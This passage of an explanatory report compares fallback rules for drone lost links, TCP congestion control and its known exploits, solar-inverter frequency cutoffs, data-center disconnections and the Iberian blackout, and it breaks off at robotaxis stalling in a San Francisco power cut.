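| How the route arrived | First entry (seconds after delivery) | Final entry (seconds after delivery) | Rated effectiveness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
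| On the display | 58 | 63 | 8.8 |
| On paper | 43 | 110 | 5.6 |
| By the pilot's voice | 105 | 228 | 5.0 |

When a drone turned two minutes after controllers received its route, those who had heard the route by voice were often still typing it in, and some hadn't started.

Surprisingly, the controllers preferred the runs in which they could not talk to the drone's pilot at all. We can probably infer little from this about the value of talking, because when the radio worked, the pilot read out the seven-element route over it, and when it failed, the route came on the display or on paper. Reading out the route tied up a busy frequency, the controller had to repeat everything back, and either of them could make a mistake. Controllers rated overall safety at 6.9 out of 10 when the pilot read out the route one minute after the code appeared, and at 8.5 when the pilot waited four minutes. Some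 said one minute left them too little time to prepare.

The display marked a waiting route with a small letter T. One controller never noticed the T and so never entered the route. Thompson and colleagues suggested adding a beep or a blinking light.

The researchers recommended that controllers get the route within two minutes, although controllers could manage if it took four, and that the drone then stay on its old course for at least four more minutes. The evidence for that four-minute minimum is mixed. With four minutes' notice instead of two, controllers reported less work from the lost link and felt they had resolved it more safely, but they rated the safety of the whole run slightly lower. The typing times are stronger evidence, since nearly all the controllers had finished within seven minutes, though one took more than ten. The study also tested only one lost link at a time, in traffic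 that some controllers found easier than in their daily work.

Under these recommendations and the ICAO paper's four-minute decision time, a drone at 160 knots would fly about 27 nautical miles from when its link fades to its first turn.

Controllers also need to know where the drone will turn. Thompson and colleagues considered having it turn a set time after it starts transmitting code 7400, but chose a named point on its route instead. With a timer, a controller who notices the code 30 seconds late will misplace the turn of a 214-knot drone by 1.8 nautical miles. A named point is the same for everyone, and it lets the operator check beforehand that the new route avoids restricted airspace.

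### A predictable route through busy airspace

Even when a controller knows the drone's route in time, other aircraft may have to move out of its way. In 2024, Sakakeeny and colleagues estimated how many, using simulated cargo drones flying into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas. The airport is about 15 nautical miles northwest of Dallas–Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports.

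The researchers simulated 99 flights by a drone version of the Cessna Caravan, a small propeller aircraft often used for regional cargo. Eleven drones flew each of nine routes, ten minutes apart. Four routes followed ordinary flight plans, each from a different direction, and four followed the standard lost-link steps from the same directions. The ninth was a detour for drones coming from the southeast. The surrounding traffic was a replay of about 4,700 real flights recorded on one day in January 2022, at a time when the airport is usually busy with morning arrivals.

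The standard steps send a drone that is not yet on an arrival route straight to the initial approach fix. Only one runway at Alliance has suitable landing equipment, and its initial approach fix is about 43 nautical miles northwest of the airport. From most directions, a drone can reach that point by skirting the crowded airspace around Dallas and Fort Worth, but from the southeast, the straight line crosses the middle of that airspace and passes directly over Dallas–Fort Worth International.

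For each flight, the researchers counted the different aircraft that came within 1,000 feet vertically and 5 nautical miles horizontally of the drone. They repeated the count with a horizontal limit of 3 nautical miles, the usual standard near airports. The table gives the median for each route, with the 3-mile figure in brackets.

| Arriving from | Flight plan as filed | Standard lost-link route | Detour |
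|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 4 (3) | 4 (3), same route | – |
| Southwest | 6 (2) | 4 (3) | – |
| Northeast | 6 (3) | 4 (3) | – |
| Southeast | 7 (5) | 8 (6) | 4 (3) |

Because the replayed aircraft could not react to the drone, these numbers are a rough measure of how many aircraft a controller or another pilot would have had to move, not of near collisions. By that measure, the standard route from the southeast was twice as disruptive as the detour. It kept the drone within 30 nautical miles of Dallas–Fort Worth International for about 29 minutes, compared with about 7 on the detour. But the standard route was only slightly more disruptive than the ordinary flight plan, which also crossed the busy area. From the southwest and northeast, the standard route was less disruptive than the flight plan under the 5-mile limit, but not under the 3-mile limit.

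These counts all come from one airport on one morning, and they varied widely even between drones on the same route, depending on when they flew, from none to eight in the most extreme case. Still, it seems safe to say that a straight line to a published point, which is about as predictable as a route can be, can go through the worst possible place.

The detour could be just as predictable if the operator or the airport published it. So the conflict is more between one simple rule for every airport and rules that suit each place than between predictability and low disruption. The ICAO paper allows for special procedures where traffic is dense or the airspace complicated. These give controllers and operators more to learn, and if each operator wrote its own, controllers would again face the patchwork of procedures that troubled them before. One procedure for each airport, as Thompson and colleagues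 recommended, would avoid most of that. A detour also keeps an out-of-contact drone in the air longer, which matters if its fuel is low or the weather is getting worse.

### Who gives way at low altitude

The drones in these simulations were large and flew under instrument rules, with a controller to move other traffic away. Small drones at low altitude often have no controller, so avoiding collisions depends largely on who has the right of way. Small drones in the US must currently yield to all other aircraft. The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would partly reverse this for drones flying beyond their operators' sight.

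The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that the proposal would give these drones the right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would have to yield to any crewed aircraft broadcasting its position through the standard *ADS-B Out* system or another approved device. It would also have to yield to aircraft taking off or landing, and to any crewed aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas.

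The broadcasting exception exists because a drone can avoid an aircraft that transmits its position but needs additional sensors to detect one that doesn't. The FAA proposed to require these sensors only in the busier controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone might be unable to detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting, so a duty to yield to it would be hard to carry out.

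Pilots of crewed aircraft have much the same difficulty, since they must notice a drone before they can yield to it. More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed the right-of-way proposal. Many commenters saw serious practical problems in asking crewed aircraft to yield to drones, and others objected that rules that vary by area would cause confusion. None of the four exceptions is for balloons, which have priority over other aircraft under the existing rules.

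Much of the disagreement is about who should pay to make aircraft detectable. Some commenters thought every crewed aircraft at low altitude should have to broadcast its position, and many were interested in portable devices that would cost less than ADS-B Out. A smaller group wanted drone operators to bear more of the cost by fitting drones with sensors that can detect any aircraft. Others replied that such sensors were too expensive and not yet proven. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but left the requirement out of the proposal because of the cost.

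When right of way depends on a signal, a broken transmitter can also leave a pilot and a drone following different parts of the same rule. If the pilot's device stops working without warning, the pilot still expects drones to yield, but a drone that receives no signal keeps going because it has the right of way. When the FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks in January 2026, it asked whether existing devices can warn their users of a failure and what the drawbacks of requiring such a warning would be.

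On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. It was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The agency had published the proposal almost eleven months late. Ryan also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

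## How computers on the internet back off when the network is congested

The internet has no equivalent of an air traffic controller, who can move other aircraft out of the way of one that has failed. Computers split their data into *packets*, which routers pass from one line to the next. If packets reach a router faster than the next line can carry them, they wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the router discards new arrivals. The line stays overloaded unless the computers sending over it slow down, but none of them has information about how many others are sending or how fast.

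Most computers on the internet send data more slowly when the network is congested, following a published rule that is part of the *Transmission Control Protocol* (TCP). Under TCP, the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives, and the sender resends whatever seems to be missing. TCP existed for years without an adequate rule for congestion.

### The collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the flow of data from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory to the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The internet had about 10,000 users at the time, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*. More of these drops, known as "congestion collapses," followed. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the trouble to how TCP software handled packets that seemed lost.

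If a sender received no acknowledgment within a set time, it treated the packet as lost and sent it again. The software based this time on the average round trip, with too little allowance for variation. Round-trip times can vary by a factor of 16 on a network running at 75% of its capacity, but these timers could cope with loads of 30% at most. At higher loads, computers sent new copies of packets that were still waiting in a queue. The copies lengthened the queue, which delayed more packets and led to more copies. Resending is a sensible fallback when one computer loses one packet, but when every computer did it on a crowded line, it worsened the congestion that had triggered it.

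### Jacobson's remedy

Van Jacobson and Michael Karels reasoned that a connection running steadily should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. An acknowledgment is evidence that one has left. The number of packets a sender may have in transit at once is its *window*, and the new rule adjusts this number:

1. Begin with a window of one packet and add one for every acknowledgment, which doubles the window with each round trip.
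2. Once near the last known safe level, add only about one packet per round trip.
3. When a packet is lost, halve the window.
4. If acknowledgments stop altogether and the timer runs out, go back to one packet, and double the waiting time after each further failure.

The cut has to be proportional because of how queues grow. Let L be the average length of the queue in one interval, N the new traffic and γ the effect of traffic left over from the interval before, including the retransmissions it causes:

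L(now) = N + γ × L(before)

If γ is above 1, the queue grows exponentially, so senders must cut their rates at least as fast. Any increase must be slow, because congestion is easier to cause than to clear. But senders have to keep increasing their rates, because they get no signal when another sender finishes and frees capacity.

A computer backs off when one of its packets goes missing. Jacobson and Karels estimated that damage destroyed far fewer than 1% of packets on most routes, so a loss almost always meant a full queue. Every router already discarded packets when its queue overflowed, so the signal needed no new equipment. On wireless links, radio interference also destroys packets, so a loss is weaker evidence of congestion. Similarly, an AI agent may be unable to tell from an error message whether to wait or give up.

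A computer that backs off sends the other computers no signal equivalent to two red lights or code 7600. They notice only that fewer of their own packets go missing, and they don't need to know more because they are all following the same rule.

Jacobson and Karels tested the rule with four simultaneous transfers over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second. Without the rule, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions, one transfer ran at half a kilobyte per second, and about a quarter of the capacity was wasted. With it, 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the four transfers used the whole link. Two of them ran at 8 kilobytes per second and two at 4.5 because the receivers' software differed. Jacobson and Karels had chosen conditions that would cause congestion, but these weren't far from everyday use.

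The current rule for the timer is in Paxson, Allman and colleagues (2011), *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, an internet standards document. A sender keeps a running average of the round-trip time and of how much it varies, and waits for

timeout = average + 4 × variation

but for at least one second. With an average of 0.1 seconds and a variation of 0.02, the formula gives 0.18 seconds, which the sender rounds up to 1. If nothing gets through, it resends the packet 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after the first attempt, as the wait doubles from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8. The episode ends when an acknowledgment of new data arrives and the sender recalculates its timeout. Software may be more patient than this but must not be more aggressive, and the document notes that the internet's stability depends to a considerable degree on senders getting it right.

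### Two senders on one line

The rule also tends to even out the shares of senders that have no information about each other. Suppose two of them use a line with a capacity of 100, one sending at 80 and the other at 20. The line is full, so both lose packets and halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Then both increase their rates at the same pace until the line is full again, with one sending at 65 and the other at 35.

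| Step | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Both climb by 25 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Both climb by 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |

The gap between the two senders' rates halves each time both halve their rates, and it stays the same when both increase by the same amount. After n rounds the gap is 60 ÷ 2ⁿ, so the two senders end up close to 50 each.

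Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain proved in 1989 that rules of this kind lead to equal rates if both senders lose packets at the same moment and are the same distance from their receivers. These conditions rarely hold in practice, as Philip, Seshan and colleagues explain in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*. If A's acknowledgments return in half the time B's take, A adds a packet to its window twice as often, and each added packet raises its rate by twice as much, so its rate climbs four times as fast. If the two start again from 80 and 20, they halve to 40 and 10, and A then gains 40 while B gains 10. This returns them to 80 and 20, so the cycle repeats and their rates never become equal.

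Now suppose A and B are both sending at 50, equally far from their receivers, and A stops halving its rate. When the line fills, B drops to 25 while A stays at 50. They split the free 25 equally as they speed up, which takes B to 37.5 and A to 62.5. In the next round B halves to 18.75 and climbs back only to about 28. B loses a quarter of its rate every round, and after ten rounds it has less than 3 left. MIT's *Preparation for Recitation 14* (2009) describes the same spiral, in which the cheat takes the capacity that honest senders give up, which causes more losses and makes the honest senders give up more.

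A pilot gains nothing by turning left when the other turns right, but a greedy sender does best by keeping its rate while everyone else halves theirs. The rule therefore fails Lewis's fourth condition, that everyone should want the last person to conform as well. If both senders refuse to slow down, the line stays overloaded. Knowing exactly what the others will do makes cheating easier, since A can count on B to yield.

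### Retrying at the same moment

Following the rule can also cause trouble when everyone's timer starts at once. Suppose a server fails briefly and cuts off 1,000 clients, each programmed to retry after 1 second, then 2, then 4, and so on. If the server can accept 100 requests at a time, it turns away 900 clients on the first retry, and those 900 all try again 2 seconds later. Doubling the wait delays the retries but doesn't spread them out. At 100 clients per attempt, the last ones get through on the tenth retry, 1,023 seconds after the failure.

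The cure is to have each client choose its delay at random within a window, and to double the window after each failure. Suppose that the server can handle 100 requests per second and that each window begins when the last one ends:

| Window | Clients still waiting | Requests per second | Clients served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 seconds | 900 | 450 | 200 |
| 4 seconds | 700 | 175 | 400 |
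| 8 seconds | 300 | 38 | 300 |

All the clients get through in about 15 seconds. A client has no information about how many others are waiting, so it can't choose the right window in advance, but doubling the window soon makes it wide enough. The designer can publish this fallback in full, including the odds of each delay, and the server's operator can use it to predict the load, but not when any one client will return. Power grids have a similar problem when many devices disconnect at the same moment.

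TCP's timeout has no random part. Connections have different round-trip times, which would spread out their retries somewhat, but the one-second minimum removes much of that variation. For example, calculated timeouts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 seconds all become 1 second.

### Two ways to exploit the rule

Under this rule, a sender speeds up when acknowledgments arrive, so the receiver has some control over the sender's speed. Savage, Cardwell and colleagues showed in *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (1999) that a dishonest receiver could make a standard sender transmit as fast as the receiver chose, for example by acknowledging data before it arrived. Even a cautious version of this trick halved the time a web download took over a real network. The weakness was in the published rule itself, so every sender that followed the standard had it.

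The greedy receiver is trying to get the data, but an attacker could acknowledge data early to many senders at once just to make these honest computers flood the network. *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* put the worst-case traffic at 30 million times the attacker's own bandwidth. Savage and his coauthors showed that a modified TCP could remove the weakness they had found. Engineers who later worked on defenses found no evidence that any TCP software was exploiting it.

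The other exploit makes senders too slow. Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003), in *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, used short bursts of traffic, each just long enough to fill a router's queue and make the honest senders lose their packets. Those senders then waited a second, as the standard required. The next burst was timed for the end of that wait, so they lost packets again and had to wait again. The attacker sent nothing between bursts, so the line was mostly idle while its users waited for congestion to clear.

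In an experiment over the internet between two Swiss universities, the attack cut a download from 9.8 megabits per second to 1.2. The attacker sent an average of 0.9 megabits per second, less than a tenth of the victim's original rate. The victims were vulnerable because they followed the rules for backing off, and because the minimum wait was published and the same for all of them.

Kuzmanovic and Knightly considered two defenses. One was to have routers detect and restrict the attacker. In simulations, a router program designed to catch senders that take more than their share missed the attack when its timing was most damaging, because the program measured traffic over longer periods, and the attacker's average over those periods was modest. Measuring over shorter periods would also have caught many legitimate senders, since ordinary traffic comes in bursts too. But some later work found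 that other methods of managing router queues made the attack less effective.

The other defense was to randomize the minimum wait. If each sender waits between a and b seconds, an attacker who knows the range can time each burst for the slowest sender, but those that wake earlier can use the line in the meantime. With many senders, the first wakes soon after a, so the line is in use for roughly

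(b − a) ÷ b

of the time. Waits between 1 and 1.5 seconds would therefore save about a third of the line's capacity. A single sender would wake after 1.25 seconds on average and keep only 0.25 ÷ 1.5, or 17%. (Some operating systems already had about this much randomness by accident, because they checked for expired timers only every half second.)

Widening the range by lowering a makes senders return too early when the congestion is real, and widening it by raising b makes honest users wait longer. Kuzmanovic and Knightly concluded that randomizing could weaken the attack but not prevent it. Random delay works far better against accidental crowding than against an attacker, who can learn the range and adapt.

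### Why most senders still comply

In their slides, Savage and colleagues ask, "Why doesn't everyone cheat?" They suggest that cheating takes both motive and opportunity. People who run web servers have the opportunity, since they control how fast the servers send, but they have an economic reason to share the network. People downloading files have the motive but appear to have no opportunity, because they only receive. The trick with early acknowledgments undermined this last point by giving downloaders a way to cheat.

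Few others can stop a computer that doesn't back off. Most internet providers forward packets in the order they arrive, so a computer that sends twice as many gets twice the capacity. *Congestion Safety Audits* gives several reasons why senders have mostly followed the rule to back off anyway. For years the rule came built into operating systems, and almost every sender used the same version. A company that opens several connections at once wants them to share fairly with one another. Large companies also restrain themselves to avoid bad publicity and so that their competitors will do the same. This mutual restraint is easier to maintain because a few big operators account for much of the traffic. Many homes in rich countries also now have bandwidth to spare, so senders need to back off less often.

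These reasons are plausible, but Philip and colleagues argue for them without testing them, and they admit that some pressures have the opposite effect. Companies reward engineers for making their own service faster, so a change that slows everyone else's service can go unnoticed.

In 1994, TCP Vegas began to treat growing delay as a sign of congestion, without waiting for packet loss. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* credits it with inspiring much of the later research. But Vegas never spread widely, because its senders slowed down earlier than the convention required and other senders took the capacity they gave up.

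Google's BBR, released in 2016, had the opposite problem. BBR stands for "bottleneck bandwidth and round-trip", the two quantities it estimates to set its speed, and its first version did not slow down every time a packet was lost. In a test by Google, one BBR connection took 40% of a line's capacity and left 60% to a connection using Cubic, a common algorithm that does slow down after losses. When other researchers ran the test with 16 Cubic connections, BBR still took 40%, and each Cubic connection got less than 4%. An equal share would have been about 6%. By 2019, BBR carried around 40% of internet traffic, according to *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (2025).

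After critical press coverage, Google revised BBR twice. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and third versions by how much speed Cubic lost to them, beyond what it would lose under equal sharing. In the conditions where the first version had been worst, this extra loss was 81% smaller with the third. It changed little on fast lines with long delays, and in some tests a long Cubic transfer still recovered slowly after short bursts of BBR traffic.

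Some routers can mark packets to warn of congestion before they have to discard any. *BBRv3 in the public Internet* (Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues, 2024) found a worse result with this marking switched on, where a single connection using the third version could take more than 99% of the bandwidth from five Cubic connections. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's standards, requires the third version to coexist better with Cubic before it can become a standard. That gives Google a reason to keep improving it, but Google can use it without that approval and does so on all its sites.

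How much a service slows others on the same line depends on more than its congestion control algorithm. *Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) ran pairs of popular services over a shared line and compared each one's speed with its fair share, meaning an equal split in which any capacity one service can't use goes to the other. On a line of 50 megabits per second, YouTube can use at most 13, so a file download running beside it has a fair share of 37. The losing service in each pair got 72% of its fair share on average. YouTube used a version of BBR, yet it was among the services that slowed their competitors least. On a line of 8 megabits per second, its competitors averaged 117% of their fair share, perhaps because a video player can lower the picture quality when bandwidth is scarce.

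The most aggressive service was Mega, a file-sharing site that left one competitor with 16% of its fair share. Mega downloads a file over five connections at once. TCP's rule applies to each connection and doesn't limit how many a service may open. Even if every connection followed the rule perfectly and got an equal share of the line, a service with five connections would get 83% of the line when competing with a neighbor that had one.

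So the convention seems to have held well enough to prevent another general collapse, but not to guarantee fair shares. *Congestion Safety Audits* proposes that companies publish a minimum amount of bandwidth they will leave to others, test regularly whether they meet it, and commit to a deadline for repairs. For example, a company might promise to leave competing traffic at least 25% of its fair share and to fix any failure to do so within 180 days. This would add a promise about effects on others to the existing rules about a sender's own behavior.

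Routers could also enforce fairness. Jacobson and Karels pointed out in 1988 that only the routers, where traffic meets, have enough information to do so. With *fair queueing*, a router keeps separate queues and serves them in turn, so a sender that doesn't back off mostly lengthens its own queue. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, found that BBR's third version and Cubic shared a Wi-Fi link much more fairly under FQ-CoDel, one such scheme. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) reports that without good queue management, the two swung back and forth, with one rising toward 7.5 megabits per second while the other fell to 2 or 3.

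The main obstacle to using FQ-CoDel is installing it. *An Empirical View on Content Provider Fairness* (2019) noted that it would have to run on millions of devices. Even then, a router that gives every connection an equal turn would give five turns to a service that opens five connections.

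## Solar inverters set to switch off at the same frequency

Devices on a power grid can act in unison because they all measure the same frequency, whereas senders on the internet detect congestion from their own lost packets and so rarely all slow down at exactly the same moment. Grid frequency is the number of cycles that the alternating current completes each second. It is identical across the continental European grid, from Portugal to Turkey, apart from differences lasting a few seconds. It rises when generators feed in more power than customers use and falls when they feed in less. Operators must keep it near 50 hertz (Hz) because equipment disconnects if it strays too far.

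Solar panels feed the grid through an *inverter*, which turns their direct current into alternating current. Under German requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006, inverters on the low-voltage network had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, according to Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys.

The rule made sense for a single device. A fault sometimes cuts a few streets off from the main grid, and solar panels there could keep the wires live when a repair crew expects them to be dead. An unusual frequency is a sign that an area may have been cut off. Degner, Arnold and colleagues recall in *Utility-scale PV systems* that small generators generally had to "disconnect at the first sign of trouble". Solar power was also negligible when Germany adopted the rule. By mid-2012 the country had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of it, around 70% on the low-voltage network.

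A 2011 study found that about 9 GW of German solar power could switch off together at 50.2 Hz, while the reserve of the whole European grid could cover a loss of 3 GW, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi). Suppose a fault cuts off customers who were using 2 GW. If the resulting surplus pushes the frequency to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, 9 GW of solar power switches off. The 2 GW surplus becomes a 7 GW shortage, more than twice what the reserve can cover. Döring, whose firm carried out the study, put the worst case at about 14 GW, which would leave a shortage of 12 GW.

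Döring notes that the frequency in Germany rose to the 50.2 Hz threshold during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006, when there was still little solar power to lose. Simulations in ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, showed that losing a lot of it could make the frequency fall so fast that the first emergency measure, which automatically cuts off some customers at 49 Hz, would not prevent a collapse.

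### Spreading out the response

Germany changed the rule for new inverters first, with a voluntary arrangement in April 2011 and a compulsory one from January 2012. An ordinance of July 2012 then dealt with those already on roofs. Its text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), ranks the possible repairs for the low-voltage network:

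1. Bring the inverter up to the standard for new devices, under which output falls gradually as the frequency rises.
2. If that would mean replacing the inverter, program it with a similar gradual curve from an older guideline for larger systems.
3. If that too would mean replacing it, give it a new cutoff, either one of the eight values 50.3, 50.4 and so on up to 51.0 Hz or, if it allows finer settings, one of the eight from 50.25 to 50.95 Hz.
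4. If even this would require a new inverter, leave it alone.

For the gradual rule, suppose that an inverter must give up 40% of its output for each hertz above 50.2. If it was producing P when the frequency passed 50.2 Hz, its output at a higher frequency f is

P × [1 − 0.4 × (f − 50.2)]

A rooftop system that was producing 20 kilowatts (kW) would produce 20 × (1 − 0.2) = 16 kW at 50.7 Hz. The table shows the old rule and both kinds of repair applied to 9 GW of solar power, with the new cutoffs spread evenly over the eight values from 50.3 to 51.0 Hz.

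| Frequency (Hz) | Lost under the old rule (GW) | Lost under the gradual rule (GW) | Lost with eight cutoffs (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 50.3 | 9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 50.5 | 9 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 50.7 | 9 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 51.0 | 9 | 2.9 | 9 |

The later rows will often not apply, because each reduction also slows the rise in frequency. Suppose there is the same 2 GW surplus and other power stations don't respond. With eight cutoffs, the first group of inverters removes 1.125 GW at 50.3 Hz. If the frequency still climbs to 50.4 Hz, the second group removes the same amount, which turns the surplus into a shortage of only 0.25 GW, and the other six groups keep running. Under the gradual rule, the inverters shed 3.6 GW per hertz above 50.2 Hz, so the frequency settles at 50.2 + 2 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 50.76 Hz, with no shortage.

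Reconnection is spread out too. An inverter with a new cutoff may reconnect once the frequency falls back to that cutoff, after a delay of at least 30 seconds that keeps it from switching on and off repeatedly.

So a fallback can be standard even if its timing and size vary across devices. Two pilots who meet head-on must make the same turn, but inverters on a grid need to switch off at different frequencies. They still follow one published rule, which a grid operator can use to calculate how much power will be lost at each frequency. Neighbors don't need to know when any particular inverter will switch off. Random delays spread out network retries in a similar way, but the ordinance required transmission operators to supply the cutoff for each inverter, so that the cutoffs were evenly distributed over the solar capacity in their area.

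### Changing hundreds of thousands of devices

Installers usually had to visit each site, because only systems well above 100 kW could often be adjusted remotely. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a presentation from the forum that writes Germany's technical rules for grids, counted about 315,000 systems in need of a retrofit and estimated the cost at €65–175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. Döring puts the count at about 400,000 and the cost at €175 million.

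FNN expected installers to manage 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, so 315,000 would take 29 to 37 months, and the ordinance allowed 29. It set the earliest deadline for the largest systems and exempted those of 10 kW or less, which covers most family homes. Owners did not pay for the work, but those who failed to cooperate could lose their guaranteed price for solar power. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that the retrofit had reached 200,000 systems by August 2014 and attributed delays to the number of parties involved. Varying the cutoffs when the inverters were new would have been much cheaper.

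All countries on the continental grid share one frequency, so one country's settings endanger the others. ENTSO-E calculated that the grid could safely have at most about 6 GW of installed capacity set to switch off at 50.2 Hz. It expected 8.2 GW to still have that setting after Germany and Italy had finished their retrofits, with another 9 GW set to 50.5 Hz. ENTSO-E proposed dividing the safe amount among countries in proportion to the capacity each had at risk before any retrofit, so that countries that had acted early would not be disadvantaged.

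The grid had a similar problem at low frequencies. According to BMWi, wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. Staggering these cutoffs would have been a poor fix, because each generator that switches off when the frequency is too low deepens the shortage and brings the next cutoff closer. When the frequency is too high, by contrast, each one that switches off helps to lower it, so the later groups may not have to switch off. The ordinance instead requires these generators, and the retrofitted solar systems, to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz, well below the level at which operators start cutting off customers.

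### Data centers that left the grid together

Large users of power can also disconnect together, which leaves the grid with a surplus. On the evening of 10 July 2024, lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's automatic switches repeatedly reconnected it, as designed, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reports in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers.

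The data centers had disconnected themselves rather than being cut off by the utility. Data centers switch to batteries when the voltage dips, and many return to the grid as soon as it recovers. But some also count the dips and, typically after three in one minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

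According to NERC's timings, no minute contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would not have tripped. The data centers could have chosen that setting if they had known how the line's switches behaved, and the grid operators could have planned for the loss if they had known about the counters, but neither side had this information in a usable form. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centers at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong, but that companies had copied the same designs from site to site without coordinating them with one another or with the utility. Savalia wants utilities to publish how their lines reconnect, and data centers to document which disturbances they can withstand.

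The grid coped in 2024. Its frequency rose only from 60 Hz, the American standard, to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage back down. In a larger event on 22 July 2026, a single fault in Northern Virginia led data centers to drop 2,970 MW of demand. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, this sudden loss raised the voltage, which made a second group of data centers disconnect another 1,099 MW. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, again without serious harm to the grid. The first group's fallback had triggered the second's, so their different timing gave no protection.

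Six days before this event, the US energy regulator had ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards for data centers by the end of 2026. PJM expects that rules on which dips a data center must ride through will follow in 2027. Texas has had such rules since August 2026. When planners don't know a facility's real settings, the Texas grid operator advises them to assume that it will disconnect after a fairly mild dip and not come back. This gives the facility's owner a reason to disclose the settings.

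### Disconnections in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, generators disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, which helped cause a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal. Voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so when one disconnected, it also stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose for the plants still connected.

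According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the official findings, a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later, Badajoz lost 727 MW, and within about two more seconds another 928 MW disconnected across several provinces. The two countries then fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 their alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were down. Automatic systems cut off customers as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers does not correct high voltage and can raise it further, as later happened with the Virginia data centers.

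Some of the generators did not follow the published rules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the full report, describes plants whose cutoffs were below the required voltage, and others that disconnected instantly when a short delay might have let the peak pass. The rules also left almost no room for error. Spain allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts (kV) at times, while the limit elsewhere in Europe was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

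Even the grid operator's own measurements could be a poor guide to when a plant would disconnect. Modern Power Systems, citing the panel's earlier findings, reported that the Granada transformer disconnected because of high voltage on its lower-voltage side, while the main network beside it was at 417.9 kV, within the normal range. Many rooftop systems also seem to have switched off, and operators could neither monitor nor control most of them.

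Better settings alone might not have prevented the blackout. The panel found no single root cause, and the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's judgment that the key problem was ineffective voltage control. Some conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and operators had to switch on other voltage-control equipment by hand, which took too long. The disconnections still turned a voltage problem into a blackout within half a minute, but spreading them out would only have slowed the cascade, because each one made the next more likely.

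Most of the panel's remedies are meant to keep generators connected and make them counteract voltage changes. The panel also recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, when a wrong setting takes only one plant offline and they still have time to correct it.

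## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic: San Francisco and Wuhan

A power cut can also stop battery-powered cars. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, kept running at first, but by evening some were standing in intersections with their hazard lights flashing (Fortune, 2025).

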